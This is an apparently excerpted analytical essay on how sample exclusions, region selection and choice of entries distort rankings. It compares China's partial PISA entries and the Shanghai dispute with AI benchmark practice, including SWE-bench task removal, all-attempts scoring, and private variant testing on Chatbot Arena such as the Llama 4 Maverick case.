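Invalid answers are harder to handle, because the model may be able to answer correctly but fail to use the required format. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) compared models' choices between two options with people's, and excluded trials in which a model gave no answer or more than one. All of the roughly 3,000 trials remained for most models, but as few as 2,082 remained under some conditions for one small model, Minerva-7B. Its result therefore describes only the trials in which it followed the instructions.

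The marking software can also distort a score. OpenAI found that GPT-4o's score on GPQA rose from about 46% to 54% when another model extracted its final answers, instead of a program that searched for a fixed text pattern. For GPT-4.1 the difference was less than a point. A leaderboard that used the simpler program would have overstated GPT-4.1's lead over GPT-4o by about 8 points because of how GPT-4o formatted its answers.

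### Removing faulty tasks

Testers have a good reason to remove some tasks. If a coding task's tests reject correct fixes, a model can do the job properly and get no credit unless it happens to guess the detail the tests expect. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to address this problem. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes how software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark, with three developers checking each task, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI also published the reviewers' notes on all the tasks so that anyone could check its decisions.

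Faults remained, and people looked for them mainly among the tasks that models had failed. Epoch AI found 85 tasks that none of the top five systems could solve, examined 40 of them and judged 14 invalid. OpenAI later audited 138 tasks that o3 had not consistently solved (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*). Auditing failures is a sensible way to find tests that are too strict, since these reject correct answers, but it misses tests that are lenient enough to accept wrong ones. Removing only the faults found this way can therefore raise the audited models' scores but never lower them.

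Suppose two models each solve 350 of 500 tasks, or 70%. An auditor reviews only the tasks the first model failed and removes 30 that are faulty, 10 of which the second model had passed. The first model now scores 350 out of 470, or 74.5%, and the second scores 340 out of 470, or 72.3%. The tie has become a two-point lead, although neither model has changed and every removal may have been justified. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark instead of rescoring its models this way.

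A removal is fair if the tester sets the rule before seeing the results, applies it to every model in the comparison and discloses how many tasks it removed, preferably naming them. OpenAI's use of 477 tasks does well by this standard when OpenAI's models are compared with each other, but less well when they are compared with Anthropic's, because the two companies scored different sets of tasks. If a company reruns only its own model's failures and discards those it can blame on the software, the removal is unfair even if the software really was to blame, because its rivals' models had the same kind of failures and those failures still counted against them.

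NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports on an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified that has 731 public tasks. A PISA-style 5% limit on exclusions wouldn't help here, because testers would have to keep most of the flawed tasks.

### Which attempts count

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so a tester also has to decide how many attempts to allow. If a model has a chance *p* of getting a question right each time, and its attempts are independent, then in *k* attempts:

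chance of at least one right answer = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

chance that all are right = *p*^*k*

If a model has an 80% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has a 99.8% chance of solving it at least once in four attempts, but only a 41% chance of solving it all four times. The same model can therefore look nearly perfect or rather poor, depending on which figure is reported.

Counting the best attempt makes sense if the user can tell which answer is right. A programmer can run the tests and try again, and Aider's polyglot coding benchmark allows one retry. Someone who asks a medical question usually can't tell the good answer from the bad ones, so the failed attempts matter.

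Google researchers built a benchmark around this difference. The questions in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) had to be easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture aren't steaming. The benchmark has 544 questions, in 136 groups of four close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. From these answers, the researchers estimated the chance that a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly on four attempts each, which requires 16 correct answers.

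The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. On the stricter measure they averaged 86%. The gaps between models also widened: Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be right. First place can change too. If one right answer in four is enough, GPT-6.2 Sol is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra by 98.4% to 97.9%. If all four must be right, Astra leads by 97.5% to 95.8%. (Sol's half-point lead is well within the margin of error.)

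Astra's results also show why the simple formula can mislead. Astra answers correctly 97.8% of the time, so if its attempts were independent, it would have only a 70% chance of getting 16 right in a row. It scored 92.4% because its errors are concentrated on a few questions that it gets wrong almost every time. Those errors may be less of a problem than random ones, since users can learn to avoid the questions that cause them.

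Strict scoring also makes it matter more how refusals are counted. Kelly and colleagues counted them as failures, reasoning that a model shouldn't refuse basic, harmless questions. Opus 5.5 refused on only 1.6% of attempts, but this lowered its strict score from 67.4% to 63.0%. Claude Haiku 5.5 hit the output length limit on 2.0% of attempts, spread over 15% of the groups. The researchers also recalculated the ranking with every refusal, cut-off answer and software error counted as correct. Only three pairs of neighbouring models changed places, so the main results don't depend on counting these as failures.

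### Questions chosen because models failed them

These scores don't measure how often models fail easy questions in general, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They applied a similar rule, using seven models, to the variants. Leaving out the questions that every model gets right lowers the average, which is the reverse of Catalonia's mistake.

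The filter was fairly loose. Five models with four attempts each had 20 chances to fail, so a question that each model gets right 95% of the time would still have a 64% chance of getting into the test. Of the 18 models in the ranking, 16 came out after the researchers had finished writing questions, so those models' mistakes did not affect this filter. But the researchers used answers from models in the ranking later, when they checked the questions for faults and cut each group from five variants to four. If no variant in a group was faulty, they dropped one that models usually got right, which made the test a little harder. New models also tend to share weaknesses with their predecessors, so the scores are probably lower than they would be on a random set of easy questions.

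The researchers filtered in the opposite direction for people, keeping a group of questions only if at least three of four people answered its first question correctly. Human accuracy was 80.3% before the researchers removed any groups and 90.8% on the questions that remained. All four people were right on only 63% of those remaining questions. That isn't directly comparable with one model answering four times, but it suggests that people would also score well below 100% if every answer had to be right.

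Humanity's Last Exam, the set of 2,500 expert questions that inspired the Google benchmark's playful name, used a much stricter filter. Its creators tested every question on leading models and rejected any that a model could answer (University of Sydney, 2026). Those models were therefore bound to score badly at first. Some of their failures would have been bad luck, so later models, which weren't used to choose the questions, could do better on those questions without being more capable.

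## Can a few regions stand for a whole country?

PISA's rules limit exclusions to 5% of students, but they also allow mainland China to leave out most of the country. It has only ever entered either Shanghai or a group of four well-off regions, and these have usually come first.

| Round | Regions | Science | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 and 2012 | Shanghai | 1st | 1st | 1st |
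| 2015 | Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu, Guangdong | 10th | 6th | 27th |
| 2018 | Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang | 1st (590) | 1st (591) | 1st (555) |
| 2022 | The same four | no result | no result | no result |
| 2025 | The same four | 1st (597) | 1st (612) | 2nd (527) |

The four regions had also signed up for 2022, but according to OECD's *PISA 2022 participants*, they couldn't collect data because schools were closed.

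The OECD names these entries carefully. It called the 2015 group B-S-J-G (China), after the regions' initials, and calls the current one B-S-J-Z (China). Its *Executive Summary* for 2025 refers to "Chinese jurisdictions". News reports are less precise. 崔 (2026), in *最新PISA测评结果公布 中国内地学生表现居前列*, reported for the state news agency Xinhua that mainland Chinese students were among the best, and named the four regions only in the second paragraph. Fortune (2026) wrote about students in "mainland China" and added in brackets that only four provinces had taken part.

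*학생 학업성취도 中이 美 압도⋯기술경쟁 새 변수 떠올라* (정, 2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal compared the four Chinese regions with the whole United States, found a gap of 149 points in mathematics, and converted it into more than seven years of schooling. The OECD warns against using its conversion that way. The comparison also sets four of China's most successful regions against every American state, including the weakest.

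### Why the rules allow it

PISA's standards apply to adjudicated entities, which are countries, regions or similar populations whose data the organizers check and may report separately. Under Standard 1.1 of the OECD's technical standards, the target population consists of students at schools "located within the adjudicated entity". The national project manager and the OECD's contractors negotiate the details, and the PISA Governing Board, which represents member governments, approves the list of entities. The definition doesn't require a region to resemble the country around it, or the rest of the country to take part.

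If testers can't reach a remote school in Jiangsu, its students count towards the 5% limit on exclusions, but students in Gansu, a poor inland province, don't count because the whole province is outside the target population. Under the standards' glossary, an inaccessible school is an exclusion only if it isn't "part of a region that is omitted".

China's 2018 sample easily met the required numbers and may be a very good one, but it is a sample of only four regions. Critics sometimes describe this limit as a flaw in the sample itself. Caixin's *China Tops Global Education Test Amid Persistent Criticism of Cherry-Picking* (2019) called China an exception to the rule that participants must test at least 5,000 students from 150 schools, drawn from various regions and social groups. According to the OECD's *Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang (China)* (2019), 12,058 students from 362 schools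 took the test. They represented 992,302 students, which is more than all the 15-year-olds in Germany but only 81% of those in the four regions.

### The dispute over Shanghai

Tom Loveless, an education researcher, made the best-known case against the OECD's handling of China in three essays for the US think tank Brookings, published from October 2013 to January 2014. He argued that Shanghai was unlike the rest of China, that the OECD knew of results from other provinces and hadn't published them, and that many migrant children were missing from Shanghai's schools by age 15.

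Nobody seriously disputed that Shanghai was unusual. Its output per person was twice the national figure. About 84% of its high school graduates went on to college, compared with 24% nationwide, according to SCMP's *China falls from top in global education ranking*. Andreas Schleicher called Shanghai "an exceptional case" in 2012. But he also said that students in much poorer parts of China did remarkably well, a claim based on results that outsiders couldn't see.

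In December 2010 he told the Financial Times, "We have actually done PISA in 12 of the provinces in China," and said that even some very poor areas came close to the OECD average. In 2012 the BBC reported that students in nine provinces, some poor and some rich, had taken the tests to give a representative picture of the country, but that the Chinese government had not allowed the OECD to publish the data. Loveless concluded that the government had apparently been allowed to choose the provinces and then, after seeing the scores, to decide which scores to release.

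Schleicher called this "complete nonsense" in a radio debate on 10 December 2013. He said the OECD had an agreement with Shanghai, where a US company had drawn a representative sample. In other provinces, he said, the Chinese authorities had been "experimenting with PISA" themselves, and those data were not representative. Later that month, he and Marc Tucker, who ran an American education think tank, wrote in Education Week that many countries ran such trials. They said Shanghai was the only mainland province that had volunteered to take part fully, and that reporting the other results would have been irresponsible.

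This reply is partly right. The OECD's current standards let a country give PISA's tests to students outside the international sample and keep the results out of the international database, so running trials in other provinces wouldn't have been improper in itself. But Schleicher had cited the trials for three years as evidence about China, and he didn't explain why results too unrepresentative to publish were good enough to use that way. Eight days after the radio debate, he told CNN there was "no question" that rural Chinese schools did better than similar schools almost anywhere else. Neither he nor Tucker addressed the BBC's report of a government veto.

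The case against the OECD is that it made a claim about a whole country that nobody else could check. Loveless didn't show that anyone had hidden bad scores. If Schleicher described the unpublished scores correctly, they were good, and publishing them would have helped China's reputation.

### The missing migrant children

China's household registration system, hukou, ties public services to the place where a family is registered. By 2013 Shanghai had opened its public schools to many migrant children up to grade 9, but students had to take the high school entrance exam where they were registered. The OECD's own economists wrote in 2013 that migrant children in Shanghai could attend only vocational high schools. Loveless argued that many therefore left the city shortly before they were old enough for PISA, and that others had never come because their parents had left them behind in their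 home villages.

He supported this with population figures. Shanghai had 23.0 million people but reported only 108,056 15-year-olds in 2012. Portugal, with 10.6 million people, reported slightly more. Across 64 PISA participants, 15-year-olds made up an average of about 1.29% of the population. At that rate, Shanghai would have had 296,060, which is 188,004 more than it reported.

Zhang Minxuan, the president of Shanghai Normal University, objected that Shanghai had a low birth rate and many young migrants without children. In Japan and Germany, which also have low birth rates, 15-year-olds were only about 0.97% of the population. Applying that share to Shanghai gives about 223,000 15-year-olds, so low birth rates could account for some 73,000 of the missing teenagers, leaving about 115,000. Childless migrant workers would explain some of these, because they add to the population without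 adding teenagers, but it is hard to say how many.

Census data from 2010 are better evidence that children were leaving. Among children in Shanghai without local registration, there were fewer than 40% as many 14-year-olds as one-year-olds. Loveless warned that these figures should be interpreted carefully because they compare different children at one moment. A recent rise in births to migrants could produce a similar pattern. But given the exam rules, one would expect many children to leave before high school.

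Schleicher replied that the restrictions on migrants had long since changed and that PISA had covered resident migrants in Shanghai just as it did elsewhere. Loveless had already written that "this is not a sampling issue". Both men could be right about the sample. PISA can draw a perfect sample of the students in Shanghai's schools, and it will still contain no one who has moved back to a village in Anhui. (Caixin later repeated a stronger criticism, that only registered residents of Shanghai had taken part in 2012. Schleicher's account contradicts it, and Loveless's argument doesn't depend on it.)

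Shanghai's score was therefore probably about right for the students who were there. But it gave much weaker support to the OECD's praise of Shanghai as an example of what schools could achieve in "a diverse social context". If a city sends away many of its disadvantaged teenagers, the scores of those who stay can't show how well it educates a diverse population. Loveless also found that the PISA reports for 2009 and 2012 never mentioned hukou.

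### How far off could a Chinese average be?

The arithmetic is the same as for exclusions, except that the missing share is far larger. Let *M* be the average for the four regions, *s* their share of China's 15-year-olds, and *g* the number of points by which the rest of the country is behind them:

national mean = *M* − (1 − *s*) × *g*

In China's 2020 census, the four regions had about 196 million of the mainland's 1.41 billion people, or 14%. Their share of 15-year-olds is probably lower, because they attract working adults whose children often stay elsewhere. If we assume a share of 10%, the national mean is 9 points below the four regions' mean for every 10 points by which the rest of the country trails them. The table shows how large that gap would need to be for China's national mean to fall to Singapore's mean or the OECD average in 2025.

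| Subject | Four-region mean | Gap that puts China level with Singapore | Gap that puts China level with the OECD average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 597 | 41 | 128 |
| Mathematics | 612 | 54 | 166 |
| Reading | 527 | already behind | 73 |

Using 14% instead of 10% would raise the two science figures only to 43 and 134.

If students in China's richest coastal regions were about two years of schooling ahead of those in the rest of the country, China would lose first place in science. A gap of that size seems quite likely. A gap of 128 points, or more than six years, is harder to believe for the whole of the rest of the country. In reading, a national average close to the OECD's is much easier to imagine.

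Schleicher's 2010 remark gives another way to estimate the science score. If the rest of China scored the OECD average of 482, the national mean would be about 494, level with Türkiye and in roughly 18th place. He was talking about some very poor areas, so the rest of China as a whole could score above 482. But the estimate relies on the same unpublished data that Loveless complained about.

Guangdong took part in 2015, so there is some published evidence from outside the current four regions. The three regions that joined Shanghai that year were all well-off. Tes' *Pisa* noted that some academics had expected impressive results from them, but China's ranking fell. After Zhejiang replaced Guangdong, the science average rose from 518 in 2015 to 590 in 2018.

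Suppose Guangdong had half the students that the 2015 entry represented, and Zhejiang scored as well as the other three regions, whose scores didn't change. For replacing Guangdong with Zhejiang to explain the whole rise, Guangdong would have had to score 446, or 144 points below the others. That is a large gap for one of China's richer provinces, so something else probably changed too, such as the quality of the samples or how hard students tried. Even if the swap explained only half of the rise, Guangdong would have been about 70 points behind, and many poorer provinces have never had a published result.

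The OECD had evidence in 2019 that wealth alone can't explain the four regions' high scores. Fortune (2019) reported that household incomes there were well below the OECD average, and that the most disadvantaged 10% of the students tested there read better than the average OECD student. This still doesn't tell us much about poor children in Gansu, because poor children in Zhejiang have Zhejiang's teachers and school budget.

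The four regions' scores are more useful for tracking those regions over time. From 2018 to 2025, the regions gained 21 points in mathematics and 7 in science but lost 28 in reading. Choosing strong regions raises the scores, but the drop in reading shows that they can still fall over time.

### Regions that enter as regions

Other places have entered PISA separately without causing this sort of argument. Massachusetts took part in 2015 alongside the national American sample and scored 529 in science, while the United States scored 496. Readers could compare the two scores to see whether Massachusetts was typical. If they had seen only the Massachusetts score and taken it as the national one, they would have overestimated American students by 33 points. Catalonia and Murcia likewise have their own samples within Spain's.

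Buenos Aires was closer to the Chinese case. In 2015 the OECD judged that Argentina's national sample didn't cover enough of its schools to be comparable, but it reported the capital separately, as "CABA (Argentina)". Readers of the main tables therefore saw the capital's score but had no valid national score to compare it with.

In 2025, the OECD's science table also included Dushanbe, the capital of Tajikistan, at 334 points; the Kurdistan Region of Iraq at 352; and "Ukrainian regions (17 of 27)" at 448. The Ukrainian label is the best of these because it shows how many regions are missing. A similar label for the four Chinese regions, "Chinese regions (4 of 31)", would be much harder to mistake for the whole country than a string of initials.

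Entering only part of a country doesn't guarantee a high rank, either. India entered two states, Tamil Nadu and Himachal Pradesh, for the 2009 assessment. *China's PISA toppers use less AI. Singapore students uses more* (2026) puts India 72nd out of 74. India hasn't taken part since and has given no official reason.

### When a country can withdraw

A government that has already held the test may still not want its results published. Standard 14.3 lets participants withdraw their data, but "only prior to obtaining access to data from other participating entities". Each participant first receives its own database and can review it. The OECD shares the data with other participants only after the national authorities approve. The Governing Board sets the deadline for withdrawing.

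Under the OECD's rule, a government has to decide whether to publish its results before it knows how it ranked against other countries. If it could see the full table first, a government willing to publish only a top-ten place could withdraw after coming 11th, and every country below it would move up a place. If several governments did this, the published ranking would be missing many of its disappointing results.

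A country does know how its own students answered, though. PISA repeats some questions from earlier rounds, so a country can see whether its students did much worse on them than last time. Estonia couldn't have known before the deadline that it was a point behind Ireland in reading, but a country whose results had fallen steeply could guess that its rank would drop and withdraw in time. Standard 14.3 itself doesn't require a country to give a reason. Outsiders could notice the withdrawal by comparing the published results with the list of participants that signed up, but the other participants never see the withdrawn data.

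The rule also comes too late to affect which regions take part. A government can try out PISA's questions in a dozen provinces, see which do well, and enter the best four in the next round. Announcing the regions in advance helps only a little. ACA, a European association for academic cooperation, reported beforehand that Beijing, Jiangsu and Guangdong would join Shanghai in 2015. The early announcement kept China's government from choosing regions by their 2015 scores, but the government had already run trials in other provinces and could still replace Guangdong afterwards.

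Caixin reported suspicion about that swap but gave no official reason for the change. *透视PISA中国成绩单* (欧, 2026) reports that He Dongtao, an official in Zhejiang, said the aim of taking part was to learn about the strengths and weaknesses of Chinese education, not to compete for rank. That may well be true, but a government competing for rank could have made the same swap without breaking PISA's rules.

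## What does a rank mean when companies choose which model versions to enter?

AI companies can pick their entries for a leaderboard much as a government can pick provinces for PISA. When a company trains a new model, it usually ends up with several variants that are good at slightly different things. On Chatbot Arena, probably the most closely watched AI leaderboard of 2024 and 2025, companies could test their variants on the site's visitors, look at the scores and make only one public.

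### How votes become a score

Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, and other universities launched Chatbot Arena in 2023. Its operators later renamed it LMArena, and then Arena. In each "battle," a visitor types in any request and votes for the better of two replies or declares a tie.

Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians also apply to sports and games. It gives each AI model *i* a strength β_i and assumes that:

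chance that *i* beats *j* = 1 / (1 + e^(β_j − β_i))

Arena's software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, then converts them to points:

score = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × β

A model rated 400 points above another should win ten battles for every one it loses. With a lead of 100 points it should win 64% of the time, and with a lead of 10 points only 51.4%. The formula can also compare two models that have never been matched against each other, because if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should usually beat C.

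Factors other than the quality of the replies also affect visitors' votes. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from a new kind of battle, which starts in the middle of an ordinary chat. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, these voters tended to favour the reply on the left, and models from the same company as the model they had just been using. Arena added terms to the formula to correct for both habits.

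After *n* votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's score has a standard error of about 347/√*n* points, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. That is large compared with the gaps between the top models. On 5 December 2025, the top three models on LMArena's *Text Arena* leaderboard had 1491, 1481 and 1471 points, with margins of error of 7 or 8 points each. The top nine were within 43 points of each other. LMArena gave the third-placed model a rank range of 2nd to 6th.

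### The audit

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited the site using records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Eight of the 13 authors worked for Cohere, a Canadian company whose models compete on the leaderboard. The paper acknowledges this and explains that the work began with a complaint. Cohere's researchers thought one of their models was appearing in too few battles. When they asked the organizers about it in November 2024, they learned that some companies were testing several variants in private.

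Arena removed private battles from the data it released, so the researchers collected their own data. From January to March 2025, their software joined about 150 battles a day, 5,864 in all, and asked the anonymous models to identify themselves. From the answers, the researchers identified 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, ten from Google, seven from Amazon and none from university labs. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that can interpret images.

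This method is rough because models can misidentify their maker. Several of LMArena's own experimental entries replied that they were ChatGPT. But LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes several of the paper's claims without challenging the count of 27. LMArena's own figures also suggest the practice was common. Its *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 tests of unreleased models, alongside just over 400 public ones.

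The timing of changes at the top of the leaderboard also suggests that companies had several variants ready. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, and an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November. A different Google model regained first place the next day, almost certainly too soon for Google to have built it in response.

Models can also disappear from Arena after they enter. Arena's public code listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles by spring 2025. They described all 205 as "silently deprecated". Some of the 47 listed models were probably among the 205, because the two figures add up to more than 243, so the number retired without notice may have been as low as 158. Retirement affected 80% of the models that companies keep to themselves and nearly 90% of those that anyone can download.

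A retired model keeps the score from its old battles while visitors' requests change. The share of requests in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, and a model retired in between got no credit if it was good at Russian. It is as if a country that last took PISA in 2009 had stayed in the 2025 table with its old score. In a simulation of four models, the researchers gradually switched from one type of task to another over 2,000 battles. When they retired one model halfway through, the final ranking changed for all four.

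### How much luck is worth

Suppose a company tests 27 variants that are all equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus some luck. A single variant has a 2.5% chance of scoring at least 1.96 standard errors too high. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is about even:

1 − 0.975^27 = 0.495

On average, the highest score among 27 equally good variants is about 2.0 standard errors too high, and the highest among ten is about 1.5 too high. The table converts these errors into points, using the standard error after 1,000 votes (the minimum Arena now requires) and after 3,000.

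| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best, in standard errors | In points, after 1,000 votes | In points, after 3,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

An excess of 13 points would have been larger than the gap between first and second place in December 2025, but the model would win only about 2 more of every 100 battles.

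The two sides' estimates for this part of the problem are fairly close. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, Singh and colleagues put the excess at 17.7 points. They used an approximation, √(2 ln *N*) standard errors, which is too high unless the number of variants *N* is enormous. LMArena said the effect was about 11 points, and the exact calculation gives 14.

The researchers also tried it on the real leaderboard. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling LMArena that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

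LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. With margins of about 21 points on each score, two copies of the same model would differ by an average of 12 points, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. But the complaint still stands, because a company that can publish the higher of two noisy scores and discard the lower one benefits from this noise.

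### When the variants really differ

A company gains more than luck by entering several variants, because they are rarely identical. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The gap is a little over two standard errors, so Arena's visitors probably did prefer the higher-scoring version.

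If the variants' true scores differ, the spread of their measured scores (the standard deviation) has two parts:

measured spread² = true spread² + noise²

Suppose the true spread is 20 points, a figure the paper uses as an example, and each variant has 3,000 votes. The measured spread is then √(20² + 6.3²), or 21 points, and the best of 27 variants scores an average of 42 points above the typical one. The real share of this lead is the true spread squared divided by the measured spread squared, or 91%. About 38 of the 42 points are therefore due to the variant being better, and the other 4 to luck.

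Singh and colleagues count the whole lead as bias and point out that it never disappears, however many people vote. LMArena counts the real part of the lead as a benefit, since testing helps companies find their best model. LMArena is right about what the score means, because if the company releases the variant it picked, its customers get the model that earned those 38 points.

The ranking may still be unfair to a company that didn't know it could test several variants. In the paper's simulation, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because its maker tested several versions and the rival entered only one. Testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points on average. (A summary box in the paper gives 100 points for ten variants, and some news reports repeated it, but the main text and appendix support the lower figure.)

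LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily, and the result does depend heavily on that spread. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies a measured spread of about 27 points. The 38-point gap between the two larger Aya models is consistent with that figure, but a single pair is weak evidence.

The "best" variant is also only the one Arena's visitors like most. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, became suspicious when a Gemini model that had disappointed him ranked far ahead of everything else, while Claude 3.5, which he found among the best for daily use, ranked much lower. The Decoder, an AI news site, also reported that he was surprised to find small models with little knowledge of the world near the top. A company that picks variants by Arena score will tend to pick whatever earns votes there, even before it trains a model on Arena's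 data.

### Llama 4 Maverick

LMArena's defence of private testing assumes that a company releases the variant it tested. Meta didn't do this with Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. Its announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced in *llama 4*, praised Maverick's performance for its cost and cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". (People still call Arena's points Elo, after an older rating system.) That score put Meta second. The Maverick that people could download was a different version. It came 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

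A fall of 30 places is far too large to be explained by luck in choosing the best of 27 versions. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, in which it wrote long, heavily formatted replies with a lot of emoticons. LMArena can also adjust scores for length and formatting, but with this adjustment it fell only to fifth. Either the experimental version had other advantages over the public one, or the adjustment missed some of what visitors liked, such as its chatty tone.

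Meta had partly disclosed the difference by calling the model "experimental" in its announcement, but LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this version was customized to please human voters. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained its models on test questions. He attributed the models' uneven quality to online services that were still setting them up. That might explain some bad first impressions, but not why Meta advertised the score of a model it hadn't released.

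Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, was blunter. He told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks the released model 15th of the 101 models it was tracking at the time, on an index that combines many benchmarks. That is a respectable result, but Meta's launch claim suggested a rank much closer to the top.

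### Arena's reply and its rules

LMArena rejected the charge of favouritism. It said that any company could test as many variants as it liked, within the site's capacity, and that big companies tested more because they built more. It had helped Cohere itself test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. (The paper lists six from Cohere, and says that the four on the main leaderboard were for its experiments.)

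LMArena also denied having an "unstated policy", pointing out that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But in the same reply it promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that companies may test several variants, so the old rules evidently hadn't made this clear. In the original policy, LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, had promised to be open enough for others to "reproduce our analysis". Outsiders couldn't do that for private tests, because the published data didn't include those tests.

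LMArena's best argument is that fresh votes soon remove the bias. The company chose its variant using the old votes, so those are too favourable on average, but the votes that come in after release are not. If the site combines both:

remaining excess = initial excess × old votes / (old votes + new votes)

With 27 equal variants and 3,000 votes each, the initial excess is 13 points. It halves after another 3,000 votes. By the time a model has about 14,000 votes, as the leaders did in December 2025, the excess is less than 3 points, well inside the margin of error. The argument is right about luck, but a company announces its rank on launch day, before any new votes come in, and few newspapers will return to the story once the score has settled. New votes for an unreleased variant also wouldn't have made Maverick's score more relevant to people using the public version.

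Since 18 September 2025, Arena has marked a score as "preliminary" if the company tested the model anonymously before release. The mark stays until the model has "enough fresh votes". Arena's first proposal set a definite threshold of 2,000 fresh votes, but it would have applied only when a company tested more than ten variants at once. The mark doesn't show how many other variants the company tested.

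Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, gives companies more control over the testing of unreleased models than of public ones. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it is "unable to pause or terminate the process", and it publishes the score even if the company objects. A company can test several variants of an unreleased model under anonymous labels, receive each score privately and withdraw any variant at any time. The policy reserves only 20% of battles for public models, so up to 80% may include an unreleased one.

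A company can therefore compare a private variant with every public rival before deciding whether to release it, while a government has to decide whether to withdraw from PISA before it sees other countries' results. Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every private score permanently and to limit companies to, say, three variants at a time. Arena did neither, but it adopted another of their recommendations and now keeps a public list of retired models.

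The policy does guard against a repeat of the Maverick case. If a company wants a score before its model is available elsewhere, it has to confirm in writing that the version on Arena is identical to the one it will release, and publicly promise to release it within two weeks of the score. If it misses the deadline or releases something different, Arena takes the model off the leaderboard until it can test the public version.

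An apparently later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, was online in late October 2026. It requires models to be available worldwide and allows only the companies that built them to submit them. It also drops a line that let companies choose a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. If Arena has stopped allowing this, the change closes a possible loophole, because a few lines of instructions can change a model's style considerably. This version still lets companies test several variants and withdraw them. Arena's changelog up to 26 October and Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, which run to 3 December, record no change to private testing.

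### Choosing which benchmarks to report

Arena's operators at least know which variants they have tested. When a company announces a new model with a table of benchmark scores, outsiders usually can't tell which other benchmarks the company ran and left out.

A table of accurate scores can still mislead. If two equally good models are tested on 20 benchmarks and luck decides the winner of each, the first model has a 98% chance of winning at least six. Its maker can then publish only those six results. The second model's maker can almost certainly do the same with a different six. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) warns that a company can also choose which rivals to include, and often retests them itself. *GardenBench* (2026) notes that outside testers have sometimes got lower scores than the models' creators reported.

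Companies can have good reasons to drop a benchmark, though. The best models now score above 90% on MMLU, so it hardly separates them. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU or MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Nobody would suspect these models of doing badly on either benchmark. But Indian developers' strongest results were on those two, which left few shared scores for comparing their models with the leaders. The study adds that a company may also leave out a benchmark because of its cost or for strategic reasons.

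Companies can have a stake in the benchmarks they report. When OpenAI announced its o3 model at the end of 2024, it emphasized the model's result on FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics benchmark. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's creation and had agreed with its creators to keep this secret until o3 came out. Readers who knew about the funding might have wanted to see o3's results on other mathematics tests.

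One way to limit the effect of a company's choices is to use benchmarks that its competitors also chose. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) collected the main results tables from five releases that year, by Anthropic, OpenAI and three Chinese companies, and kept only benchmarks that at least two of them had reported. This excludes benchmarks that only one company chose, but it can't recover any that all five left out.

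*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) provides the best evidence against widespread cherry-picking. If companies mostly report benchmarks on which their models do well, or tune their models for the benchmarks they report, those models should look stronger on reported benchmarks than on others. The researchers estimated models' capabilities separately from nine benchmarks that leading companies had reported at least once and ten that they hadn't. They found no statistically significant evidence of either practice.

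This makes a large, general distortion less likely, but a modest one would be hard to detect with only 19 benchmarks. The study also put a benchmark in the first group if any leading company had ever reported it, so it couldn't show whether a particular company had left its worst results out of a given table.

### Choosing the setting and the tools

Even after a company has chosen a model and a benchmark, someone must decide how to run the model. Many current models have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason before they answer. More effort usually costs more and takes longer. On coding tasks, the result also depends on the harness, the software that lets a model open files and run commands.

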